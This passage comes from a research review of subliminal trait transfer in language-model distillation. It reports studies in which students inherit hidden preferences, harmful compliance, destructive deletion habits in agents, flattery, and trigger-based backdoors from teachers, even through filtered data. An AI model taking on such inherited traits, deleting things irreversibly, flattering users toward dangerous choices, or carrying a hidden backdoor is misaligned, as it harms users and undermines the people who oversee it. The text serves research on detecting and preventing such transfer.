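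Log-linearity alone doesn't explain the difference. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add the assumption that different models share approximately the same *ψ* vectors. If that were true for number lists, an owl teacher's numbers should pass on its owl preference to any student. Associations in ordinary prose, such as the one almost any model makes between a formal answer and a formal writer, may be much more similar across models than associations between numbers like "087" and owls. Blank and colleagues found evidence of such differences between models. Steering vectors from one model usually helped it predict numbers from a teacher built on the same model, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

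A related effect called *phantom transfer* seems to confirm that visible meaning helps a trait pass between different base models. The teacher answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's favorite subject. The remaining answers can still influence students built on other base models, but later investigation found subtle traces of the preference in them, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026).

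Still, a shared base is not always necessary. Tang and colleagues varied one thing at a time in small models whose full pretraining history is public. They measured how likely each student was to produce the teacher's preferred animal as the next word, and compared this with control students whose teachers had no preference. The table shows their results for number lists. The last column covers only students that scored higher than every control.

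| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

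"Initial weights" here means the random numbers from which pretraining begins. Even when two models began from the same random weights and saw the same text in a different order, the typical gain was only 6 points. Traits can transfer between unrelated models, but in most runs the effect was too weak to distinguish from the controls. The strongest cross-model results for Pythia also tended to come after training so long that the student's general language ability had begun to decline.

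Preferences can pass between different models when a student learns from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text that never mentioned the teacher's favorite animal, then trained them toward the teacher's probabilities at every position. Preferences passed between different models about as consistently as within one. The probabilities still reflected the preference, because the teacher gave words related to the animal a higher probability even where they didn't appear in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply within one model and almost vanished from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Alibaba used a similar method to train its small Qwen3 models. A developer who filters only the text in such a process would miss the probabilities, which are the most direct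 route for a trait to reach the student.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student built on the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. In the most successful version, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. Answers from a Qwen teacher had almost no effect on a student built on Nvidia's Nemotron, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training on letter counting brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

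How strongly a model passes on traits and how readily it picks them up are also separate properties. Tang and colleagues saved versions of Pythia at different points in pretraining and tested many of them as both teacher and student. One version, from a little over halfway through, influenced later versions more than it influenced itself, and learned little from any teacher. Across 13 sets of pairings, a teacher score multiplied by a student score, with a correction for how close the two versions were in pretraining, accounted for about 95–98% of the variation in transfer. Weak transfer in one pair therefore doesn't show that the teacher's data are harmless to other students.

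### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA rather than a general property of training. LoRA trains a small correction to the weights, and most experiments on open models used it. As the researchers increased its rank, the effect rose and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, the effect disappeared.

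The effect also depends on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often, at rank 32, students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves when the training and testing prompts did or didn't match. The baseline is 8.9%.

| Prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
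| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The 12.9% probably doesn't reflect weak transfer, because students trained as "ChatGPT" scored almost the same without a prompt. It may be how often the model names wolves in that setting. The researchers could also remove most of the effect by switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen". The student had learned to favor wolves when that name appeared. As with the model trained on poisoned recipes, a tester could easily miss this, because without its usual prompt the student seems to have learned nothing.

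Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, but they interpret the result differently, taking low rank to be part of the mechanism. In their view, a low-rank correction is well suited to learning a simple change like a steering vector, which makes the same addition at every step. Full fine-tuning can fit the teacher's numbers in many other ways, so it learns the vector less reliably. They also think the effect requires an *adaptive* optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, because otherwise a few weights with very large gradients drown out the signal.

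Feng and colleagues then showed that both groups had drawn conclusions from too narrow a range of settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank, but low ranks need larger steps in this setup. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the upside-down U disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the most. Trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

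The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank tested transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not make up for having fewer different lists. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 lists had a weaker preference than those trained for two passes over 25,800. An optimizer without adaptive steps also transferred the preference when there were enough different examples.

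Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorize the lists, while a student whose weights can change only in limited ways, or one with a great many examples, has to learn something simpler that the lists share, such as the teacher's preference. In support of this, they found that high-rank LoRA students also acquired the preference when large changes to the weights were penalized. They keep Blank and colleagues' idea that the preference is a simple change, but treat low rank as only one of several ways to favor simple changes.

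Other experiments also show that the effect is not specific to low-rank LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia with full fine-tuning and a non-adaptive optimizer. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which tested Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images, the average gain in the log-probability of the teacher's trait fell only slightly, from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256.

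Subliminal learning is therefore not an artifact of LoRA, but its strength depends on the training setup. Feng and colleagues report each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen rather than what a developer should expect from ordinary settings. Still, large and varied datasets increased the transfer in these experiments, and such datasets are normal in commercial distillation. In the Bayesian model of repeated learning, more data also bring a student closer to its parent.

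### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Number lists are unusual training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a preference could also pass through ordinary sentences whose meaning the teacher model could not choose. They used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then had it generate paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. A second model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the original meaning, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

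Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. For owls it was 3.6 points, which could have been due to chance. Number lists had raised the rate for owls by 48 points in the same model, so a preference that passes easily through one kind of data may barely pass through another.

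In a second experiment, the teacher had to faithfully paraphrase sentences that insulted its favorite animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students still came to prefer that animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A check of the accepted paraphrases found that the teachers had softened or reversed the meaning in only 0.3% of those about dolphins and 0.1% of those about eagles.

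The explicit message had almost no effect of its own. Students that trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training. They had learned to paraphrase insults without learning to agree with them. The experiment therefore shows that hostile content doesn't block the transfer, but it doesn't show whether the hidden signal would outweigh training data that also taught the student to dislike dolphins.

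### How faithful the copies are

Subliminal learning at least partly meets Sperber's third condition for replication, that the copy's likeness to the original must come from the original. The students in these comparisons start from the same weights, and so have the same prior, and they train on the same kind of data. No reward favors owls, but the students' preferences after training depend on their teacher's preferences.

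However, students often copy a teacher's preference inexactly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested 30 colors, 30 animals and 30 cities, and measured how training on each teacher's outputs changed the student's probability of giving every other answer in the same category. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite, and in 56.4% the answer that overtook it came from the same group, such as a similar hue or a nearby region. Nief and colleagues similarly found that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine.

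These errors resemble those that cultural attraction theory predicts. When the teacher's answer is "emerald" and the student model learns "green", the student seems to move toward a more familiar category, much as people agree more closely on "red" than on "crimson". The groups of related answers were broadly similar across five models, so the pattern probably comes partly from how language models in general represent colors, animals and cities. Zhao and Zhong also found that students moved first toward a whole group and only later toward more specific answers, so longer training may make students copy the teacher more exactly.

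Syla and Li go further and describe the effect as bringing out tendencies the student already had. The numbers would then be only a trigger, as in contagious laughter. One of Blank and colleagues' experiments suggests that this is only partly right. They steered teachers with meaningless random vectors, and the students learned those vectors too, although their preferences didn't change in any recognizable way. As in Henrich and Boyd's Moon model, the student therefore copies a direction from its teacher, whether or not it means anything, but its own pretraining determines what behavior that direction produces. This would also explain why a student with a different base model learns so little from the same numbers.

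Such copying is likely only when the student and teacher have similar base models. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek-AI distilled from R1 didn't share its weights, so they probably acquired few of its preferences this way. The same applies when a company trains its own base on answers from a competitor's model. The risk is greatest when a developer repeatedly fine-tunes one base on outputs from earlier versions of the same model, because every student then starts from the same weights its teacher did.

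To count as a replicator, a trait must also survive being copied again. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from its prompt, while the student's is in its weights and may be weaker, less specific or tied to a particular system prompt. One round of training therefore doesn't show whether the student can pass the preference on. Researchers have tested this separately in owl lineages of ten generations.

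## Visible behaviors inherited in one round of distillation

Developers rarely distill a model on lists of numbers. They usually train the student on answers to real questions, worked solutions or an agent's plans, where traits can appear in more ways, and the student often has a different base model from the teacher. Some traits affect word choices in nearly every answer, while others appear only in rare situations that the training data may not include, and this difference explains much of what students do and don't inherit.

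### An attitude to harm, learned from science questions

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a teacher's attitude to harm passes to students that learn only to answer knowledge questions. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, such as one in which a change helps the average user but badly hurts a small group. One version learned to put the harm first, and the other learned to go ahead anyway. They did the same with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

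ManagerBench measured the attitude by making a model that runs an operation choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The unmodified Qwen teacher avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. The versions were equally good at general knowledge and refused harmful requests about equally often.

The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of a teacher had answered correctly, and trained three smaller models on the correct answers. None of these students shared a base model with the teachers. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

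| Teacher | Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% | 13.5 |
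| Mistral Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 6.0 |
| Mistral Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% | 0.3 |

The last column is the difference between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers. The two Qwen teachers differed by 31.4 points, so their students reproduced between about half and nearly nine-tenths of that difference. The top two gaps are probably a little too large, because they averaged only 23.2 and 19.6 points over three training runs. The Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, but their students reproduced much less of the difference. How closely teacher and student are related doesn't explain this, because Ministral-8B, from the same company as the Mistral teachers, was influenced more by the Qwen teachers. Tang and Yen did not find the cause.

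The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding Qwen teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite, while leaving out the same number of random positions had little effect. The gap also remained when other models paraphrased the answers before training.

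Later safety training only partly removed the difference. Before preference tuning, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 14.6 points less often if its teacher had been harm-accepting rather than unmodified. After tuning, the difference was 12.8 points. For Granite, it fell from 16.6 points to 7.0.

### Destructive habits in agents

Agents can inherit habits of action in a similar way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as generating a report. The researchers filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

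The researchers tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks where an agent could either delete something or take a milder action, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The three training runs varied widely, with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Part of the increase came from the style of the plans. The teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long and usually named one tool, while the original model's plans were about 65 words long and named three or four. A student that copies the short style commits to one action immediately, and that action is sometimes deletion. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks, with reversible actions in place of deletions. Its students chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

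The students also acted on their preference for destruction when they could investigate first and a simulated environment carried out their actions. They irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for students of the reversible-action teacher and 6.4% for the original model. The students nearly always obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

It is unclear how the preference got through the filter. The filter may have contributed, because it removed 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans and left an unusual selection of tasks. Transfer can be much stronger when the trait is not filtered out. For example, on tasks that required deletion, students of the reversible-action teacher chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model.

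### How transfer grows with the change in the teacher

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a trait in the teacher. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations while the model wrote. Larger multiples made the teacher refuse less. At each strength, the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a student with the same base model on the answers.

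The table shows how often teachers and students complied with 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio is the student's increase in compliance over a control student, divided by the teacher's increase over its unmodified version.

| Model | Strength of change | Teacher | Student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0 | 1% | 2% | – |
| Llama-2 | 0.10 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Llama-2 | 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
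| Llama-2 | 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 | 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 4% | 6% | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

König and colleagues conclude that Llama-2's students stay safe below a sharp threshold, while transfer in Qwen2.5 rises steadily. They suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists the change more strongly.

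A simpler explanation is that students acquire a roughly constant share of the teacher's internal change. The Qwen student at strength 0.25 complied about as often as the Qwen teacher at 0.15 (60% and 59%), and the student at 0.15 about as often as the teacher at 0.10 (25% and 23%). At every strength in the table, the Qwen students behaved like teachers with about 60–70% of their own teacher's change. The Llama students at the two highest strengths behaved like teachers with a little over half. Compliance in Llama-2 teachers rises from 14% at strength 0.10 to 94% at 0.20, so a student with half its teacher's change would seem safe until the teacher was almost completely unsafe. The threshold may therefore come from how refusal responds to the change rather than from how much of the change passes to the student.

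These estimates are rough because each rate comes from only 100 requests and 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs at the highest strength were garbled. The researchers also didn't test whether a random change to the teacher would weaken its students' refusals.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

Two studies compared training on a teacher's sampled text with training on its full probabilities, using the same teachers for both.

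In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. The teachers then answered a broad set of harmless prompts, and a filter removed harmful answers. In a second version, the prompts were math problems.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared a broad trait with a conditional one. Some Qwen and Gemma teachers trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Others had a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. These teachers answered ordinary prompts normally but refused at least 98.5% of prompts with the trigger. Each student trained on 3,000 of its teacher's answers to general questions, none of which showed the backdoor.

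| Trait | Before distillation | Sampled text | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, learned from ordinary prompts | 6.7% | 57.6% | 71.5% |
| Harmful answers, learned from math problems | 6.7% | 25.6% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers on GPQA | 26.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Refusal when the trigger is present | 2.2% | 1.3% | 31.0% |

The first two rows are averages for Llama-3.1-8B, whose teachers gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time. The last two are averages over four Qwen and Gemma students.

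The contrast between broad and conditional traits is clearest in students trained on sampled text, which often learned to give harmful answers but never learned to refuse in response to the trigger. Students in Dang and colleagues' study also failed to inherit a habit of deleting things only after a trigger phrase, although the teacher had learned that habit less thoroughly than the unconditional one.

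The GPQA result is weaker. The students started close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their teachers had trained on the test questions. Mansurov and colleagues also trained students on number lists instead of general answers. One small Qwen student scored only 1.5 points higher on GPQA, a difference of three questions, when its teacher had trained on GPQA than when its teacher hadn't. The same comparison on ARC-Challenge, another science test, gave a difference of 8.9 points. But two Gemma students hardly improved on that test, even though the smaller one started well below its teacher.

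The amount of evidence in the sampled text can explain why broad traits pass more easily. Suppose an attitude changes 2% of a teacher's tokens and a typical answer has 300 tokens. A set of 3,000 answers then contains about 18,000 tokens that reflect the attitude. Now suppose a backdoor gives refusal a probability of only 0.01% when the trigger is absent. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 sampled answers will contain no refusals, which would leave the student no example to learn from. The teacher's full probabilities would include the 0.01% in every answer. On average, training on samples and training on full probabilities push the student in the same direction, but sampling adds noise that hides the weakest signals.

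The differences between triggers support this explanation. Transfer through full probabilities was strongest for a trigger made of three common words, "name", "difference" and "many". The student built on Gemma-4B refused 85.5% of the time with this trigger, compared with 41.5–46% with the others. Ordinary prompts often contain one of these words, which may slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing. The student also had the same base as its teacher, which makes it easier to learn from such slight changes.

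Full probabilities also let researchers separate the teacher's influence from the text's. Askin and colleagues had one model write the answers while another supplied the probabilities. When a teacher that gave harmful medical tutoring supplied the probabilities for text written by a model with a different fault, the student gave harmful medical tutoring 61.5% of the time. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 5.0%, so the teacher determined which trait passed on. The prompts affected how much of the trait passed on. Using math problems still greatly reduced the transfer, even though there were more than six times as many of them.

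### When the training data contain the trigger

Students can learn a conditional trait from sampled text if the text includes the condition. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used the meaningless string "tq" as the trigger and included it in 150 of the student's 3,000 prompts. The teachers answered it with a fixed refusal. When "tq" came at the end of the prompts, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma students refused 95–97% of the time in later tests.

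The researchers also trained students without a teacher, using human answers to the normal prompts and the same fixed refusal for the 150 others. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87–93% of the time, so they hardly needed a teacher. But the small Qwen student refused only about 10% of the time without a teacher, compared with 62% when it learned from the teacher's text and 95% when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

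Even successful students didn't copy the backdoor exactly. Sumit and colleagues measured *selectivity*, the refusal rate for "tq" minus the average rate for six other two-letter strings. Three Llama teachers had selectivities ranging from 0.09 to 0.61, but all their students ended near 0.91. Gemma teachers refused wherever "tq" appeared, while their students refused only when it came at the end, as it had in their training data. The training examples, rather than attraction, probably made the students alike despite their different teachers, since students without a teacher developed similar boundaries.

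### When the student writes the text

In *on-policy* distillation, which Alibaba used for its small Qwen3 models, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them, so the method might seem to keep unwanted traits from passing to the student.

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own writing, doesn't stop broad behaviors from transferring. In Askin and colleagues' experiments on Llama with ordinary prompts, on-policy students gave harmful answers 67.2% of the time, more than students that trained on the teacher's text. In tests on another model, removing harmful answers from the student's writing before each training step made no difference. Tang and Yen also found on-policy transfer. Students scored by the harm-avoiding teacher differed from those scored by the harm-accepting teacher by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. These gaps are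 smaller than those from training on the teachers' text, but the learning rate was also ten times lower.

Features of a teacher's style that are unrelated to the task may be easier to block. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found that students picked up these features less when they trained on text they had written themselves and minimized a measure called *reverse KL*.

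This may be because of how the training measure weights each token. Let *p* be the teacher's probability for a token and *q* the student's. *Forward KL* is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, and reverse KL is the sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*). Training changes a token's score, the number that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to

*p* − *q* for forward KL, and

*q*(*D* − log(*q*/*p*)) for reverse KL,

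where *D* is the total reverse KL. Suppose the probability of opening an answer with "Greetings" is 90% for the teacher and 0.1% for the student. The push toward that word is then 0.899 with forward KL but only 0.009 with reverse KL, about 100 times weaker. A student that writes its own text will also rarely produce the greeting, so it gets little training on how the teacher would continue from there.

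Harmful advice is different because it consists mostly of ordinary words that the student already uses. The teacher can make some of these words more likely without the student having to write in an unfamiliar way. The results of on-policy training therefore depend more on the student's prior, favoring traits that the student already shows to some extent.

### Style without skill

Students can also pick up the appearance of a good habit without the ability behind it. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to teach small models to check their work and admit uncertainty, using 1,085 examples that several larger models wrote together. At first, a Qwen3-0.6B student seemed to improve by 15.3 points on a coding test, but the test had cut off answers after 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the student's score fell from 36.0% before training to 28.0% after.

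The student had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told an answer was wrong, it corrected the answer 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5%. A larger Qwen student's score on coding tasks fell from 83.5% to 67.7%, and it tended to write essays about code instead of code, because 89% of its training examples were essays. A Gemma student trained on accurate answers about French cooking included 37.9% of the required facts in its own answers, down from 45.2%.

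Sadasivan attributes this to the uniform style of the examples. If 1,000 examples all begin warmly and use the same headings, the student is trained on that style 1,000 times, but it may see a given fact about a sauce only once. A skill is even harder to learn, because the student has to apply it to new problems rather than repeat a familiar form.

But distillation doesn't always damage skills. The Qwen2.5-7B students in Tang and Yen's experiment improved from 36.5% to at least 54.8% on new science questions after training on the Qwen teachers' answers. These students were larger than Sadasivan's models, which had at most 2.3 billion effective parameters, and they trained on correct answers to the kind of question they were tested on. Sadasivan also didn't train students on similar examples without the desired habits, so the habits may not have caused the losses.

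Reasoning models distilled from stronger teachers show a similarly mixed pattern. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. The distilled models had a slightly higher average toxicity score (20.3% compared with 17.7%), but they gave stereotyped answers about twice as often (10.5% compared with 4.9%). They also refused 32.0% of ordinary ethics questions, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models. They were better at protecting privacy. After three examples that encouraged disclosure, they revealed personal information 49.7% of the time, while the instruction-tuned models did so 96.5% of the time.

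Kini and colleagues didn't measure these traits in the teachers, so the changes may not be inherited. DeepSeek also built its smallest distilled Qwen model on a math-focused base rather than the instruction-tuned model used for comparison, so some of the differences may predate distillation.

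## Traits over many rounds of retraining

A student model that learns a trait from its teacher may not pass it on, so three studies from 2026 followed lineages of language models over many generations. Roe and colleagues taught models seven traits, such as flattery and hopelessness, and tested whether each one grew or faded. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, extended the owl experiment to ten generations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, by Guo, Wu and Yiu, measured what happened to ordinary features of language, such as irregular verbs, without teaching the models a new trait.

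| | Seven taught traits | Preference for owls | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B |
| Training data | Answers, documents or preference pairs | Lists of numbers | Continuations of text passages |
| Examples per generation | About 30 to 1,000 | Up to 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Starting weights | Fresh base, except in the main preference experiments | Fresh base | Fresh base |
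| Generations | At least 20 in the longest runs | 10 | 10 |
| Repetition | More than 1,000 models in all | Three lineages, two of them hand-picked | Two kinds of starting text, five runs per condition |
| Main result | Traits usually held or faded, but grew under continued preference training | Owl answers fell from 55.6% in generation 1 to 21.1% in generation 10 | Rare forms disappeared, and different starting texts led to similar results |

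### Imitating the previous generation

The seven traits were a mystical tone (which Roe and colleagues call bliss), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment. The researchers taught misalignment with examples of reckless financial advice. They fine-tuned the first model in each lineage on a small set of examples, sometimes only two dozen. GPT-4o-mini then graded each model's answers to 12 questions for strength of the trait and coherence of the writing, both on a scale up to 100.

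In the supervised experiments, which used restarted lineages, traits usually held steady or faded. In Qwen3-4B, bliss stayed at roughly the same level when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in the longest runs it lasted at least 20 cycles. No weights passed between generations, so the data must have carried the trait, or at least triggered it, in each cycle.

Traits rarely grew, and their growth depended on tiny details. Superstitious optimism grew in lineages that began with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by cycle 6. Hopelessness grew more sharply. The base models scored below 5 for it, and some lineages rose to between 83 and 99, while others with slightly different numbers of examples fell back to the base models' level. The lineages ended near one extreme or the other, like the beliefs in Henrich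 and Boyd's Moon model.

When a trait grew stronger, it usually damaged the model's writing. The models that became most hopeless repeated "I'm sorry" over and over, and one of the optimistic models wrote little except lucky emoji. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural defense, since a trait that ruins a model's writing is self-defeating. The defense is weaker for flattery, because models that became more flattering still wrote fluently, if repetitively, while praising users for plans such as giving up their medication.

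To test whether growth was due to luck, the researchers reran settings that had produced it, using new random numbers. When they kept the same first model, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs (25.3%). When they also retrained the first model, it grew in only one of 170 (0.6%). The second rate understates how often traits grow, because retraining often failed to teach the first model the trait at all. In one case, 14 examples brought the hopelessness score to 5% and two more brought it to 40%, so a small chance difference in training could leave the first model with almost nothing to pass on. When the first model was kept the same, rates also differed widely between traits. Hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs, while superstitious optimism did so in none of 20.

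The researchers also tested three traits in four models by having the models write free-form documents, as a small imitation of pretraining on web text. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew only when each generation trained on 30 documents, and held steady or faded when it trained on 50. One bliss document included a request that readers share it and a description of itself as a seed, but the request did not make bliss spread reliably.

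Most of these cases look more like chance than a pull toward particular traits. With 30 examples per generation, a few unusual ones can change the next model a lot, as in genetic drift. If models had a strong tendency toward bliss, it should have appeared in more than a handful of runs.

### Preference training

The results changed in the continued lineages, where Roe and colleagues used DPO to favor the latest model's answers over the original model's. Of the four traits they tested in Qwen3-4B, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, reaching an extreme level in some runs. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Growth appeared across a wide range of settings, so it did not depend on a particular number of examples.

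The models also stayed more coherent than those whose traits had grown under supervised training. Their coherence grades remained fairly high in most runs, although their sentences became very short by the fourth cycle. This is the most worrying of the three kinds of training because a model trained this way could pass for a working chatbot.

Growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a large dataset and a learning rate that stayed constant during each round, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

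A simple calculation suggests why restarting matters. Suppose the original model shows a trait in a share *p*₀ of its answers, and the latest model shows it in a share *p*. The first step of DPO raises the log-odds of the trait, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in proportion to *p* − *p*₀. If we treat a whole round as one such step of size *k*, a continued lineage follows

new log-odds = latest log-odds + *k*(*p* − *p*₀),

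while a restarted one follows

new log-odds = original log-odds + *k*(*p* − *p*₀).

With *p*₀ at 10%, *p* at 20% and *k* at 2, the continued lineage goes from 20% to 23%, 29%, 37%, 50% and 69% over five rounds, because each round's push is larger than the last and adds to it. The restarted lineage falls to 12% after one round and is near 10% after two, because each round starts again from the original model and must cover the whole distance. If *k* is 10, the restarted lineage grows too, which fits the exception, where each round could move the model further.

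The same reasoning explains why inheriting weights is not enough to make a trait grow. In supervised training, a student moves toward its parent's rate and stops there. A student that starts with its parent's weights is already at that rate, so its parent's answers don't push it consistently in any direction. Roe and colleagues found no growth when they continued the weights in document training. In supervised training on hopelessness, continuing the weights made little difference to the pattern. Preference pairs are different because the rejected answers keep pushing the model away from its earlier behavior.

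Superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original model. Even a small difference between successive models was enough to set the direction of change.

The design assumes part of the result, because it always treats the newest model's answers as better. Real users might enjoy a little more warmth but reject a model that talks like a mystic, and the trait would then stop growing. Still, a developer who repeatedly updates one model on user ratings could create similar pressure if users consistently like a trait, as OpenAI's goblins suggest.

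### Biases that the base model already has

An earlier study found much more growth without any preference training. In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of each article, and the next generation trained on those versions. A separate classifier judged each article's political leaning.

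Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. Training on the balanced articles raised this to 53.7%, and training on model-written ones raised it to a peak of 67.6% in generation 6. Centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so almost all of the added right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones.

The bias was already in the base model, whereas the traits in the newer experiments mostly had to be taught. It may matter even more that Wang and colleagues made GPT-2's output deterministic, which removes less likely choices. If a model gives a right-leaning phrase a probability of 55% and a neutral one 45%, and always writes the likelier phrase, the next generation is trained only on the right-leaning one. This is an extreme form of the sharpening that low temperatures cause, and it can amplify even a slight preference.

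The measurements are also less reliable in later generations, because GPT-2's text became repetitive and, by generation 10, largely incoherent. The classifier was accurate on real news articles, but it may not be accurate on text like this.

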